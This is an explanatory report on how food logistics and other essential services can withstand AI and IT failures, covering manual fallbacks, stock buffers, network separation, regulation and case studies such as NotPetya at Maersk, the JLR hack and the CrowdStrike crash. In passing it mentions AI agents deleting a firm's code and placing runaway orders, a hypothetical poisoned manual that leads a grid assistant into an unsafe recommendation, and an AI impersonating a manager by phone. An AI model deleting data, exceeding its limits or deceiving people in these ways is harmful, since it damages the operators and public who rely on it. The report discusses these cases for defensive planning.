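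Food logistics has both features. Suppose a forecasting program mistakes a one-day promotion for a lasting rise in demand, and an ordering program doubles its orders. The warehouse fills up, arriving lorries cannot unload, and the routing program soon has no empty lorries to send to the shops. Each program has followed its instructions. A shop that holds 1.2 days' worth of yoghurt could run out before managers traced the cause.

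Jackson argues that AI agents will make such accidents more common, because they act fast and unpredictably and firms are connecting them to already complicated systems. Jackson cites a 2026 Deloitte survey of companies that use AI, in which almost a quarter used agents at least moderately but only one in five had a mature way of governing them. The incidents so far, such as agents deleting a company's code, have mostly hurt the firms that caused them. The expectation of larger accidents is based more on Perrow's theory than on AI's record.

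AI may also be least reliable when other systems are failing. Sharma and Pursiainen (2026) argue in *Resilience Meets Autonomy* that AI can handle uncertainty that its designers could represent statistically, but struggles with crises and cascading failures that go beyond its training.

Concentration makes a single fault more harmful. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor write that when many applications rely on the same model, an attacker who finds a flaw in it can exploit them all, much as worms spread through computers running Microsoft Windows in the 2000s. Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues at Australia's national science agency add in *SoK*, a 2026 review, that otherwise independent organisations may also share a data source, a cloud provider or an update channel.

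The AI tools also need electricity, water and telecommunications. Engineers who relied on AI to restart a power grid would have to do so without it if the blackout had shut down the data centre where it ran. ARI (2026), an American advocacy group, applies the US government's tests for a critical sector to AI infrastructure. The tests include whether disruption would cause debilitating harm and whether existing rules manage the risks adequately.

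### Why correction gets more expensive

*Load-Bearing*, a report by Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, warns that people have only a limited time to fix these weaknesses cheaply. American utilities began connecting their systems to the internet in the 1990s and have struggled with cyberattacks ever since. Pendleton and colleagues think operators are repeating this pattern with AI. They expect AI to replace workers gradually, leaving fewer people able to step in or reverse course. For now, companies are spending so much on AI that they could include protective measures in the same projects.

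Suppose a grocer is installing an AI ordering system. Adding a manual mode now, with a screen for typing in orders and a printed list of suppliers, would cost £2 million. In five years the clerks will have left and the suppliers will accept orders only from other AI agents, so adding it would cost £20 million. If the grocer waits, it will pay nothing if it never needs the manual mode and £20 million if it does, so waiting is cheaper on average only if the chance of needing it is below 10%. The grocer may also discover the need through a failure, and would then bear those losses too.

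However, a measure chosen early might protect against the wrong problem. Narayanan and Kapoor warn that regulation can freeze business models and product categories too soon. Their warning is a better argument against detailed rules for AI design than against keeping a printed list of suppliers, which would help in almost any failure.

The comparison with the internet also shows that fixing fragile systems late can work. Utilities connected their systems without much protection and have spent decades defending them, and the American grid had avoided a large-scale breach by March 2026. But those utilities kept engineers who could run the equipment, and a firm that had dismissed its clerks would find a late fix much harder.

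### Manual fallback and drills

Narayanan and Kapoor favour policies that build resilience, which they define as a system's capacity to deal with harm. They think people will struggle to identify AI's risks before using it, so they want preparations that limit harm nobody predicted. A manual fallback is the clearest example. In the earlier worked example, a fallback that covered 80% of the work cut the cost of a five-week stoppage from £250 million to £50 million.

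Managers can use a drill to check whether the 80% figure is right. Suppose staff try to place orders by hand for a day and manage only 30% of them, because the suppliers' telephone numbers are stored in the system that is supposed to be down. At that rate, the stoppage would cost £175 million. Printing the telephone numbers costs almost nothing, but nobody would have thought to do it without the drill.

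The Institute for Security and Technology's *Fragile Foundations Sprint* (2026) is a 100-day volunteer project to help small American operators of essential services, including electricity, water, food and rail freight. It runs from 3 September to 10 December 2026. One suggestion is a "Day Without Internet", in which an operator practises running its service by hand. The organisers think that the internet may have become too dangerous for some of these operators, and that those operators should disconnect whatever they cannot protect.

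A day offline tests more than a drill for one program because staff lose email, internet phones and cloud storage all at once. Staff who can write orders by hand may find that they still rely on email to send them. But a single planned day cannot show whether people could keep going for weeks, and managers will probably have scheduled extra staff for it. The project has suggested the drill but has not reported that any operator has held one, and it has not yet published its findings.

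Jackson wants infrastructure operators to keep a way of running without AI, even if it is slower and costs money to maintain. If engineers redesign a system so that it works only with AI, the operator will have no older method to return to.

### Spare stock

Extra stock gives people time to start the fallback. Suppose staff would need four days to get deliveries moving by hand. The shop in the earlier example has 1.2 days of stock on average, so its shelf would be empty for 2.8 days. About 280 more cases would cover those days, whereas covering a five-week stoppage from stock would take 3,500. Extra stock is more practical for tinned food, fuel and spare parts than for yoghurt.

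Stock works the same way whatever caused a stoppage, and firms can use it before they know the cause. Jackson compares preparing for AI accidents to an earlier change in supply chains, when firms learned that disruption could make just-in-time delivery less profitable than holding more stock.

### Separate networks

Splitting a network changes how many sites fail together, though it may not reduce the total number of failures. Suppose a retailer runs 100 warehouses on one network, with a 2% chance each year of a fault that disables them all. Nobody could replace all 100 if that happened. The retailer then divides them into ten networks of ten, each with its own 2% chance. The chance of at least one failure rises to about 18% a year, while the average number of warehouses that fail stays at two a year. But a typical failure now disables only ten warehouses, and the other 90 can replace them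 by handling about 11% more goods.

The calculation assumes that the ten networks fail independently. If the retailer gave one AI agent the passwords to all ten, a fault in the agent could disable them together. Kolasky's *From Code to Concrete* calls for stress tests of AI infrastructure to check that a failure in one component would not spread. Such tests could expose links that do not appear on a network diagram.

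Disconnecting temporarily can also help. Jackson suggests that firms prepare to disconnect from outside systems during a serious incident, and that infrastructure operators learn to tell AI agents' traffic from other traffic so that they can block only the agents. A grocer that disconnected would be safer from a spreading fault, but could not send electronic orders until it reconnected.

### A mix of suppliers

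A second supplier makes a complete failure less likely. It also shortens the time a firm needs to replace a system, because staff already know how to use the alternative. If the firm in the earlier example could move its ordering to a second system in one week, a stoppage would cost £50 million even without a manual fallback.

To get that benefit, the firm must find out what each product is built on. It could ask both vendors which AI model and cloud provider they use, and whether they could keep operating without them. It must also send the second supplier enough regular work to keep the connection working, and so give up some of the discount for buying everything from one supplier.

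### Limits on what AI may control

Limits reduce the damage a system can do before anyone notices. Jackson gives the example of an agent that enters thousands of orders for a part when the firm wanted one, and proposes a maximum number of orders per hour. Suppose an agent normally places up to 200 orders an hour, its limit is 300, and a fault makes it attempt 10,000 an hour. If staff notice after two hours, they have 600 orders to sort out instead of 20,000. The limit would not stop an agent that placed the usual number of orders but ordered 10% too much each time.

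Thapa and colleagues describe a broader approach called bounded deployment, in which operators limit an AI system's authority, its connections and how far the effects of a mistake can spread. The system gets only the permissions it needs, people approve its important actions, and operators can undo what it has done. A grocer, for example, might let an agent order stock but not pay invoices or change a supplier's bank details.

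People also need a way to stop one system without stopping everything around it, as participants in RAND's Robot Insurgency exercise found. A data centre may run many customers' programs, and Jackson notes that its operator would struggle to tell which customer's AI was causing trouble. The operator might have to choose between leaving the AI running and switching off the whole building. Local officials may not know whether they have the authority to order a shutdown. They can clearly cut the power to a burning building, but Jackson expects the case of a data centre whose AI is disrupting the local grid to be much more complicated.

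### What the law requires in December 2026

The main European rules for AI in critical infrastructure do not apply yet. The EU's general AI law, the AI Act, classes AI as high-risk if it is a safety component in critical infrastructure such as transport and its failure could endanger people's lives or health, according to the European Commission's guide, also titled *AI Act*. Companies that supply such systems will have to manage their risks and design them so that people can oversee and stop them. These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act in July, and the law firm Cobalt gives the new date for these systems as 2 December 2027.

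Even then, the duties may do little for food logistics. A program that orders yoghurt is probably not a safety component, although shops could run short if every grocer's ordering program failed. A company that is able to stop an AI system may also be unable to manage without it.

The EU's financial rules deal with that second problem more directly. The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied to banks, insurers and other financial firms since January 2025, requires most of them to test their continuity plans at least once a year. They must also have a plan for moving any outside computing service that supports a critical function to another supplier or back in-house. DORA does not apply to grocers, although it covers the banks that pay their suppliers.

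The United States relies more on guidance. A presidential order told the agencies responsible for each critical sector to assess the risks of using AI there, according to a 2024 workshop report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. CSIS's *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders* reports that a June 2026 order begins to set out how the government should share cybersecurity guidelines. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) also publishes voluntary security goals for operators.

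Several groups want Congress to go further. CSIS proposes requiring, or at least strongly encouraging, a thorough check of government and civilian networks. After discussions with nearly 70 people, the OT Cyber Coalition, an industry group, made 18 recommendations to Congress and the government in its November 2026 report, *The Missing Pillar of AI Security*. It wants operational resilience to become a central aim of American AI security policy.

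### Cost and competition

A firm that pays for clerks, stock and a second supplier has higher costs than a rival that does not, so competition may push it to cut them, just as it may push firms to drop human checks. Jackson replies that resilience can itself be a competitive advantage. Long-term success depends on the benefits of AI minus the losses from accidents, so a careful firm or country that starts late can overtake a careless one.

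Jackson illustrates this with a latecomer whose accidents cost 5% less than the leader's. The result depends heavily on how costly accidents are. In the table below, AI brings each side benefits of 100 a year, and the latecomer starts five years after the leader:

| Leader's yearly accident costs | Leader's yearly gain | Latecomer's yearly gain | When the latecomer's total overtakes the leader's |
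|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 80 | 81 | After 405 years |
| 60 | 40 | 43 | After 72 years |
| 98 | 2 | 6.9 | After 7 years |
| 102 | −2 | 3.1 | Ahead from the beginning |

Resilience therefore wins the race only if accidents cancel out nearly all of AI's benefits. Jackson accepts that resilience matters less when accidents do little damage, as they have so far. The table also leaves out the cost of the protective measures and any harm the latecomer suffers from other people's accidents.

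Because each firm can be harmed by the failure of others, each may wait for the others to act. Suppose a shop needs all of five firms to get its food, and each has an independent 20% chance of being unable to work in a crisis. Food then gets through about 33% of the time. If one firm makes itself perfectly reliable, it bears the whole cost and the figure rises only to 41%. If all five halve their risk, it rises to 59%. Jackson therefore suggests that businesses coordinate or that governments take the lead.

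### Small operators

Many essential services belong to organisations with few staff and little money. The Institute for Security and Technology calls these organisations "cyber-poor" and thinks they are unlikely to use AI-powered defences. Much of the standard advice comes from large companies that worry mainly about keeping data secret, whereas a small water company mainly needs to keep the water running. The project therefore looks for engineering solutions, such as removing a connection, before adding security software. A hand-operated valve needs no updates, but staff have to drive out to turn it.

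In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (Knight First Amendment Institute, May 2026), Narayanan and Kapoor include schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies among the organisations with weak defences. They want public investment in finding and fixing the weaknesses, partly with AI. They say governments have been slow to provide it because legislators must find the money and many agencies must work together, which is the kind of government action they think the United States is worst at. Restricting a few AI companies is easier, because a president can do it without Congress.

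### When protection adds new failures

Safety equipment is also part of the system, and Perrow warned that an extra alarm might allow more unexpected interactions. Suppose a grocer installs an AI monitor that checks 10,000 orders a day and blocks suspicious ones. If it wrongly blocks 1% of orders, staff have to review 100 harmless orders every day. After a few months they may approve every blocked order without looking, including the first harmful one. The monitor might also block most orders in the week before Christmas, when unusual orders are common.

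Thapa and colleagues describe a hypothetical case of a similar problem on an electricity grid. An operator uses an AI assistant that consults manuals and technical notes during emergencies. An attacker alters one of these sources, and the assistant recommends a plausible but unsafe change. The operator, who is tired, short of time and facing many alarms, accepts it. Other programs then reuse the bad information. The case shows how requiring a person to approve every action could fail in an emergency.

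Spare stock and printed lists carry less of this risk than another AI system would, because they do not act on anything else. But they cannot detect an attack, so an operator that relied on them alone would not notice one until the damage was visible.

### Accidents and capable adversaries

People often size protective measures for accidents, which don't target the weakest defences. Suppose an ordering system has a 5% chance of failing each year, and its digital backup has a 5% chance of not working when staff need it. If the two faults are unrelated, the systems will fail together about once in 400 years. That estimate would no longer apply to an attacker inside the company's network, who could disable the backup first and then the main system. An attacker who knew that shops held four days of stock could also keep the systems down for two weeks.

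Manual methods are harder to attack remotely because there is no program to break into. An AI could still deceive the people who use them, perhaps by phoning a depot in a manager's voice. A yearly drill and a few days' stock are also far less than Paul Christiano thought people would need to survive a correlated automation failure.

Some forms of resilience might even help a hostile AI. Narayanan and Kapoor think most of the measures they propose, such as early warning systems and better technical expertise in government, would be useful however AI develops. They make an exception for promoting competition and releasing models that anyone can download and run, which would reduce reliance on a few companies but could make a superintelligent AI harder to control. Limiting powerful AI to a few companies would make it easier to supervise, but would leave more of the economy dependent on the same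 few models. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend promoting competition cautiously for now and preparing to change course if AI develops differently than they expect. Changing course would be difficult for downloadable models, because a government could not recall copies people already had.

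## What happens when one company's computers fail

Several large companies have lost most of their computers in a single day. Their experience shows how much work staff can do by hand and how long it takes to restore the systems, two things that determine how dependent a firm is on computers. The results vary widely. The shipping company Maersk still moved about 80% of its usual volume during ten days without computers in 2017, according to its chairman. The carmaker Jaguar Land Rover (JLR) made no cars for five weeks in 2025. Hackers attacked ordinary software in both cases, and there is no evidence that an AI system started either attack.

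### How NotPetya reached Maersk

In 2017 Maersk was the world's largest container carrier. It had about 800 ships, 76 port terminals and, depending on the source, 15% to 20% of world container shipping. On 27 June that year, Russian military intelligence released NotPetya, a destructive program meant to damage businesses in Ukraine.

*NotPetya*, a Columbia University case study (Steinberg, Stepan and Neary, 2021), traces how the malware reached Maersk. The attackers broke into the Ukrainian firm that made M.E.Doc, a tax program used by about 80% of the country's businesses, and hid NotPetya in the program's updates. Maersk had M.E.Doc on a computer in Odessa, and from there NotPetya could spread in two ways. It exploited a flaw in Windows computers that lacked the latest updates, and it collected passwords from each infected machine's memory and used them to enter others, including fully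 updated ones.

Maersk had not divided its network into separate parts, so the infection spread from Ukraine to offices and ports around the world within minutes. Its IT staff had planned and budgeted for a safer design, but the company never built it because such improvements did not count towards the targets that set IT executives' pay. *Cyberattacks in supply chains* (Zhang, Ba and Li, 2026), which compares seven major incidents, describes attackers taking the same route, exploiting a firm's trust in an outside supplier to bypass the defences at the edge of its network.

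A message on the infected screens demanded a ransom, but nobody could recover the scrambled data, even by paying. The attackers could do Maersk great harm, but they had no leverage over it because they had nothing to offer in return for payment.

### Ten days without computers

Staff took about two hours to disconnect Maersk's entire global network. By then 17 of the 76 terminals had stopped. The cranes still worked, but nobody knew which container should go where. Lorry drivers queued at the gates, and refrigerated containers needed temporary power to keep their contents from spoiling. Maersk's booking system had also failed, which cut off its main source of new business.

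Maersk's ships at sea sailed normally. The Los Angeles Times' *Cyberattack cost Maersk as much as $300 million and disrupted operations* (2017) reports that Søren Skou, the chief executive, told investors the affected terminals could not move cargo for up to two days. Some took longer, including the company's Los Angeles terminal, the largest in the port, which stayed closed until 1 July. Employees kept records on paper and sticky notes, and took bookings through WhatsApp and Gmail.

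Dockers at Maersk's terminal in Tacoma, on the American west coast, "did everything on paper", which slowed unloading severely for at least two days, according to a union official quoted in Fortune's *Global Shipping Giant Maersk Is Reeling From the Ransomware Fallout* (2017). The terminal is a key supply line for milk and groceries to Anchorage, Alaska, so a delay there matters more than one at a port with several others nearby.

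Meanwhile, up to 600 people at a time from Maersk and Deloitte, a consultancy, were rebuilding the network from an emergency centre in Britain. They found backups of most servers, but not of the domain controllers, about 150 machines that map the network and determine who may use each part of it. Without a controller, they had no easy way to recover the logistics data. Maersk had set up the controllers to restore one another, which would have worked if only a few had failed, but NotPetya wiped nearly all of them at once.

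After calling hundreds of IT staff around the world, the team found one intact controller in Ghana. A power cut had taken that office offline before NotPetya could infect the machine. The office's internet connection was too slow to send the data, so an employee carried the drive to Nigeria and handed it to a colleague, who flew it to Britain.

Maersk restored its ports first and its bookings soon afterwards. Its chairman, Jim Hagemann Snabe, said in a talk reported in iTnews' *Maersk had to reinstall all IT systems after NotPetya infection* that the company installed 4,000 servers, 45,000 PCs and 2,500 applications in ten days. Snabe, a former head of the software company SAP, would have expected this to take six months. Skou said that business was back to normal after two weeks, while Steinberg and colleagues put the full recovery at nearly two months. Both may be right, because cargo can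 move normally long before staff have repaired every system.

### How much Maersk's staff replaced by hand

Snabe said that volume fell by only 20% and that staff handled the other 80% manually. The fallback in the earlier worked example also covered 80%, but Snabe's figure is weaker support for such a number than it looks. He gave it in a panel discussion and did not explain how Maersk measured it. It is also an average across the company, and 59 terminals had not stopped, so a terminal working on paper may have managed far less than 80%. Many of the containers that moved in those ten days must also have been booked before the attack, when the booking system still worked.

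Maersk's accounts suggest that the loss was larger, or lasted longer, than Snabe's figure implies. A 20% fall for ten days equals two days of normal volume. Skou reported in Maersk's *Interim Report Q3 2017* (2017) that the container line's volume from July to September was 2.5% lower than a year earlier, and attributed this to the recovery effort. World container volume grew by 5% over the same period. If Maersk would otherwise have kept pace, the shortfall was about 7%, or between six and seven days of normal volume. Some customers had taken their bookings elsewhere during the first two weeks, according to Supply Chain Dive, a trade publication.

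The attack cost Maersk $250–300 million. CILT(UK)'s *A.P. Møller* puts quarterly revenue from Maersk's transport and logistics business at $8 billion, so the loss was 3–4% of one quarter's revenue. Some employees suspected the true cost was higher, and the figure leaves out losses at other firms. The head of an American trucking association put truckers' unreimbursed costs alone in the tens of millions of dollars.

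Snabe warned that human resilience would no longer be enough once every document was digital and ships sailed autonomously. More than 90% of Maersk's orders already came through the internet, but customers could still send a message and dockers could still read a label.

### How the damage spread to other firms

*Pirates without Borders* (Crosignani, Macchiavelli and Silva, 2020), a paper by three US Federal Reserve economists, measured what NotPetya cost its victims' trading partners. The economists searched company filings and news articles and identified eight large listed victims, including Maersk, the delivery company FedEx and the drug maker Merck. They then used a database of business relationships to find 233 customers and 320 suppliers of those eight companies.

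Profits change for many reasons, so the study compares each customer with similar firms that had no link to a victim. Suppose two American makers of medical equipment both earned profits worth 6% of their assets before the attack. One shipped with Maersk and the other with Evergreen, a carrier that was not hit. Afterwards, Maersk's customer earned 5% and Evergreen's earned 6.3%. The first firm's profit fell by 1 percentage point while the second's rose by 0.3, so the estimated effect of the attack is a fall of 1.3 points. Economists call this method difference-in-differences. It assumes that the two firms' profits would have changed by the same amount without the attack, which is plausible here because the two groups' profits had moved together in the years before it.

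The study's estimate for the real customers was also a fall of 1.3 points, equal to about a quarter of a typical firm's profit. The customers lost a total of about $7.3 billion, four times the $1.8 billion that the eight victims reported losing. The estimate has a standard error of 0.6 points, so the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.1 to 2.5 points, and the total could be from less than $1 billion to about $14 billion.

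Crosignani and colleagues found no significant loss among the victims' suppliers or among firms that bought from the affected customers. The victims' direct customers had no measurable loss if they had five or more suppliers in the victim's industry, but lost 2.9 points if they had one to four. Emerson's theory of dependence would predict this difference, which is some of the best evidence that having several suppliers protects a firm.

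The affected customers coped by spending cash and borrowing from banks at slightly higher interest rates, and did not cut jobs or investment. They also became less dependent on the victims. Within six months they had started 13–15% more relationships with alternative suppliers than the comparison firms had, and in 2018 they were more likely to drop the victims as suppliers.

These were mostly large firms with good credit, and the economy was growing. A small haulier with a few weeks' cash might have gone out of business, and the study would not have counted it.

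### Jaguar Land Rover

JLR halted production on 1 September 2025. It had first responded to the attack by shutting down all its systems worldwide to protect them, according to JLR (2025). It restarted production in stages from 8 October. The engine and battery plants came first, along with the metal presses, the paint shop and the centre that sends parts to the factories, as JLR (2025) announced the day before. Assembly lines in Slovakia and Solihull were due to follow that week, and the Halewood plant later. Output returned to normal by mid-November.

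The slow restart added considerably to JLR's loss. JLR produced nothing for about 37 days, then took about another 37 to return to normal. If production rose steadily over that second period, the company lost the equivalent of 55 days' output. By the same measure, Maersk lost between two and seven days.

JLR staff set up a manual system to pay suppliers' outstanding invoices and restored the automatic one in early October. But a supplier that has delivered nothing for a month has no new invoices to send, so JLR offered to pay important suppliers most of the price soon after placing an order, up to 120 days earlier than usual.

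This came too late for some firms. The Black Country Chamber of Commerce's *Black Country businesses count the cost of JLR cyber-attack* reports that, among firms that answered a survey in an area with many car-parts makers, 35% had cut hours or told staff not to work, and 14% were already making redundancies. The BBC's *'Impact on JLR supply chain might last months'* reports another survey, of 84 businesses around Coventry, in which about one in six were making redundancies. Firms in trouble had more reason to respond, so these shares are probably too high for the region as a whole.

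The surveys seem to conflict with the finding that NotPetya did not significantly hurt its victims' suppliers. One likely explanation is that a firm selling fuel to Maersk could sell it to another shipping line, but a firm making door panels for Range Rovers can't sell them to another carmaker. Many of JLR's suppliers are also small, while Crosignani and colleagues studied the yearly profits of much larger firms, which can absorb a bad month.

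The Cyber Monitoring Centre (CMC), a British non-profit that estimates the cost of cyberattacks, estimated that the attack cost the UK £1.9 billion (range £1.6–2.1 billion). It thought the attack had affected about 5,000 organisations and that JLR would bear more than half of the cost, according to the BBC's *JLR hack is costliest cyber attack in UK history, say analysts*. The estimate excludes any ransom, which could have run to tens of millions of pounds. JLR's share of the cost, more than £950 million, would be many times that. A firm in that position would save money by paying far more than attackers usually ask, if paying could prevent the stoppage. Paying is worth much less once the systems are down, because staff must still check and restart everything.

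The £1.9 billion is a rough figure. When the CMC made the estimate in October 2025, it expected JLR to recover fully only in January, based partly on how long JLR took to restart after the first Covid lockdown. JLR's output recovered sooner. On the other hand, the CMC's estimate for two attacks on British retailers earlier that year was £270–440 million, less than the £506 million the retailers reported.

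The stoppage was large enough to affect national statistics. The Office for National Statistics reported that British vehicle manufacturing fell by 28.6% in September 2025, which took 0.17 percentage points off that month's economic growth. Total output fell by 0.1%, so the economy would probably have grown slightly if vehicle production had not fallen. Part of the fall in vehicle production came from the restructuring of a commercial vehicle plant.

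JLR (2026) reported a profit of £14 million before tax and exceptional costs for the year to March 2026, down from £2.5 billion. American tariffs, weak sales in China and the end of older Jaguar models contributed to the fall, along with the stoppage. Sales to dealers fell by 23.2% to 307,900 cars (JLR, 2026), a drop of about 93,000. The stoppage might explain two-thirds of that drop in sales, since eight weeks' output at the previous year's rate would be about 60,000 cars.

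JLR's *Annual Report 2026* (2026) explains that dealers sold cars they had in stock while unfilled orders grew, so some of the income from those sales was delayed rather than lost. Sales to dealers rose by 61% between the last quarter of 2025 and the first quarter of 2026.

### Food distributors

Customers who may wait three months for a car won't wait that long for milk. Food shops reorder often and hold little stock, so gaps appear on the shelves within days of a missed delivery.

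The Co-op, a British grocery chain, shut down some of its IT systems on 30 April 2025 to contain a cyber attack. The attack emptied shelves and cost the company £206 million, according to Computer Weekly's *Jaguar Land Rover attack to cost UK £1.9bn, say cyber monitors*. Hackers had attacked Marks & Spencer, which sells food and clothing, a few days earlier. Marks & Spencer customers could not make contactless payments or collect online orders, and the company then stopped taking online orders. The combined figure for the two companies is £506 million, which implies that the attack cost Marks & Spencer about £300 million.

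In May 2025 ransomware also halted Peter Green Chilled, a refrigerated distributor that supplies Aldi, Sainsbury's and Tesco. Shoppers who can't find a product at one supermarket can normally go to another, but that helps less if both rely on the same distributor. People in a village with only one shop are even worse off because, like Emerson's home builders with a single lender, they have no alternative.

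In the United States, a cyberattack on the wholesaler United Natural Foods the same year also disrupted grocery supplies. Wilkins, in *AI Is Destroying Grocery Supply Chains*, describes empty shelves at Whole Foods after its wholesale distributor shut down. Wilkins does not say how long the shortage lasted or how staff kept deliveries going, so the case adds little to the evidence on recovery from Maersk and JLR.

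The attacks in Wilkins's article hit ordinary computer systems. Wilkins blames AI for making such failures more common but gives no evidence that AI caused any of these attacks. Alzuhair's warning about lost manual skills, which Wilkins repeats, fits the Maersk case better because that recovery relied on people who could still run a port on paper.

### Comparing the recoveries

The NotPetya cyberattack left TNT Express, a European delivery business owned by FedEx, unable to take or process orders. Crosignani and colleagues report that six weeks later, TNT's staff were still doing some of the work by hand and customers still faced delays.

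| Company | Share of its market | Main stoppage | Work continued by hand | Cost | Time to recover |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maersk, 2017 | 15–20% of world container shipping | Up to 2 days at most affected terminals | About 80% of volume across the company | $250–300 million | 2 weeks for most business, nearly 2 months in full |
| TNT Express, 2017 | – | Could not take or process orders | Some, for at least 6 weeks | $400 million | More than 6 weeks |
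| JLR, 2025 | Under 30% of British vehicle output, judging by September's fall | 5 weeks | Supplier payments, but no car production | £1.9 billion for the whole country | About 10 weeks for output |

The costs are not directly comparable, because the first two are the companies' own losses and JLR's includes its suppliers and local businesses.

The type of work probably explains much of the difference in speed. A docker can move one container without knowing where the other 10,000 are going. A car factory needs thousands of parts to arrive at the right place in the right order, and one missing part can stop the line. Food distribution has features of both. Staff can load a lorry with whatever is in the warehouse, but they need records to send each shop the goods it has run out of.

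WPP, a British advertising company, lost only about $15 million to NotPetya, partly because its systems were not fully connected. Beiersdorf, a German maker of skin-care products, used other factories to make up for lost production. Both cases support keeping networks separate, although an advertising company also has less to lose than a port when its computers stop.

### What the recoveries depended on

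NotPetya left Maersk's ships and cranes working, and the one copy of the data the company could not do without survived on a domain controller in Ghana. If the malware had damaged the cranes, staff would have had to wait for new ones, which programmers could not have installed in ten days. The controller survived by luck, because the Ghana office was offline during the attack, and a more careful attacker might have waited until the office was back online.

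Maersk could also bring in hundreds of specialists from elsewhere. They would have been much harder to find if ten companies of its size had needed them in the same week.

Rival shipping lines took some of the cargo. If Maersk carried 18% of the world's containers and lost a fifth of that business, the other lines could replace it by carrying about 4% more. If Maersk had stopped completely, the remaining lines would have needed to carry 22% more, or 56% more if a second line of the same size had also stopped. NotPetya did not harm customers who had several suppliers, but that protection depends on most of those suppliers still working.

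Banks and governments also helped. The affected customers in the NotPetya study drew on existing credit lines. JLR arranged a £2 billion loan facility in September 2025 and then a £1.5 billion loan, guaranteed by the British government, that it had still not used by March 2026. Banks could not have lent so readily if they had lost their own records.

Networks outside the company also kept working. Maersk's employees could take bookings through WhatsApp and Gmail, and the team in Britain could telephone offices around the world until someone in Ghana answered. Without telephones, the team might never have learned that the drive existed. The drive then reached Britain by air.

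## What happens when shared systems and trading algorithms fail

Maersk could rely on other companies whose computers still worked, so it matters whether a failure affects one organisation or many at once. Most affect only one, but several since 2010 have affected many, either because the organisations used the same product or because their programs reacted to one another. These wider failures spread within minutes, and people brought most of them under control within hours or days.

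### The CrowdStrike update of July 2024

CrowdStrike, an American security company, sells Falcon, a program that checks computers for signs of an attack. Falcon runs in the core of the operating system so that it can monitor every other program. If it crashes there, the whole computer stops.

CrowdStrike regularly sends Falcon new detection rules. Early on 19 July 2024 it sent a faulty one to Windows computers around the world. According to the company's analysis, the rule needed 21 inputs and Falcon's code supplied only 20. When Falcon looked for the missing input, it read memory it should not have, and Windows crashed. Many machines restarted, loaded the same rule and crashed again. Earlier rules of this type had accepted any value for the 21st input, so Falcon never had to look it up, and CrowdStrike's tests missed the mismatch.

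The company withdrew the rule after 78 minutes. By then about 8.5 million machines had crashed, Microsoft estimated. That was less than 1% of all Windows computers, but large organisations are Falcon's main customers, so the damage fell heavily on essential services. As Daily Baltic's *Digital dependence can disrupt society without AI or hackers* (2026) points out, the airlines, hospitals and banks that lost their computers had done nothing wrong. Doctors' surgeries in England could not open patient records, tills stopped working at some Australian supermarkets, and a large container terminal in the Polish port of Gdańsk had trouble handling cargo.

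This was a common-mode failure, because a hospital and a port with no dealings with each other stopped for the same reason. Unlike many separate failures, it could be fixed almost everywhere with the same repair, and CrowdStrike published the instructions within hours. Technicians had to start each machine in a special mode and delete one file. On encrypted machines they also needed a long recovery key.

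The repair was simple but slow, because crashed computers could not receive instructions over the network. At ten minutes per machine, a firm with 10,000 crashed machines would need about 1,670 hours of work, or a little over four eight-hour days for 50 technicians. The firm would struggle to hire more technicians while thousands of other firms also needed them. CrowdStrike said that about 99% of its Windows customers' machines were back online by 29 July.

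Delta Air Lines took longer to recover than its rivals, partly because its system for assigning crews could not catch up with the changes. It cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days and put its loss at $500 million. CrowdStrike's lawyers replied that its contract with Delta capped any liability at less than $10 million. A supplier with such a cap bears only a small part of the harm its mistakes can cause, so it has less reason to pay for more testing. Parametrix, a firm that models computer outages for insurers, estimated direct losses of $5.4 billion for the 500 largest American companies, excluding Microsoft. It expected insurance to cover only 10–20% of that.

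CrowdStrike had let customers delay new versions of Falcon, but not new rules. If it had sent this rule to 1% of the machines and waited two hours, perhaps 85,000 would have crashed before engineers withdrew it. The company has since begun to release rules in stages. The crashed machines did not resist repair, whereas in Christiano's correlated automation failure some of the systems would be working against the people trying to recover.

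### The American outages of November 2026

A run of failures in the United States in November 2026 looked at first like another common-mode failure. Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes*, list seven within a week:

| Date | Organisation | What stopped or slowed | Cause given |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 November | Microsoft | Email and other office services worldwide | A hidden defect in a network fix, and a failed server upgrade |
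| 13 November | Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) | Nearly all departing flights | A fault in the air traffic network |
| 16 November | United Airlines | Departing flights | Its own system outage |
| 16 November | JPMorgan Chase | Bank transactions | A software bug |
| 17 November | Apple | Music, app and support services | An internal update |
| 17 November | Marriott | Sign-ins on its website and app | A technical issue |
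| 17 November | National Security Agency (NSA) | An internal network for classified messages | Routine maintenance |

Some other reports date the Microsoft outage to 12 November. The air traffic failure, which did the most visible damage, began in El Dorado, Arkansas, where technicians were replacing an old copper line with optical fibre. MPR News' *FAA leader says ground stop caused by bad installation of new router* (2026) reports the explanation that Bryan Bedford, the head of the FAA, gave Congress on 1 December. On 21 October, technicians had tried and failed to install a router, a device that directs traffic between networks. They installed it on 13 November, even though a flaw in the fibre line was making it hard to configure. This set off a flood of messages on a backup copper line, and the flood spread through the national network.

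The FAA counted roughly 1,000 connection attempts in bursts of four to five seconds, according to EconoTimes' *FAA Network Instability Disrupts 17 Centers, Prompts Nationwide Ground Stop* (2026). A modern website could easily handle that load, but it overwhelmed the older equipment. Controllers at 17 of the 22 regional centres that direct high-altitude flights began to lose radar and radio signals intermittently. The connection attempts could reach both the main and backup lines, so signals dropped on both.

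The companies involved disagree about who was at fault. L3Harris, the contractor that runs the network, blamed two types of router that could not work together, and said the change from copper to fibre had made the problem worse. HPE, which made a device L3Harris had installed, said the device did exactly what L3Harris had configured it to do (Burke, 2026, *L3Harris Technologies*). L3Harris has asked a router manufacturer to change its software, and HPE said it was not that manufacturer.

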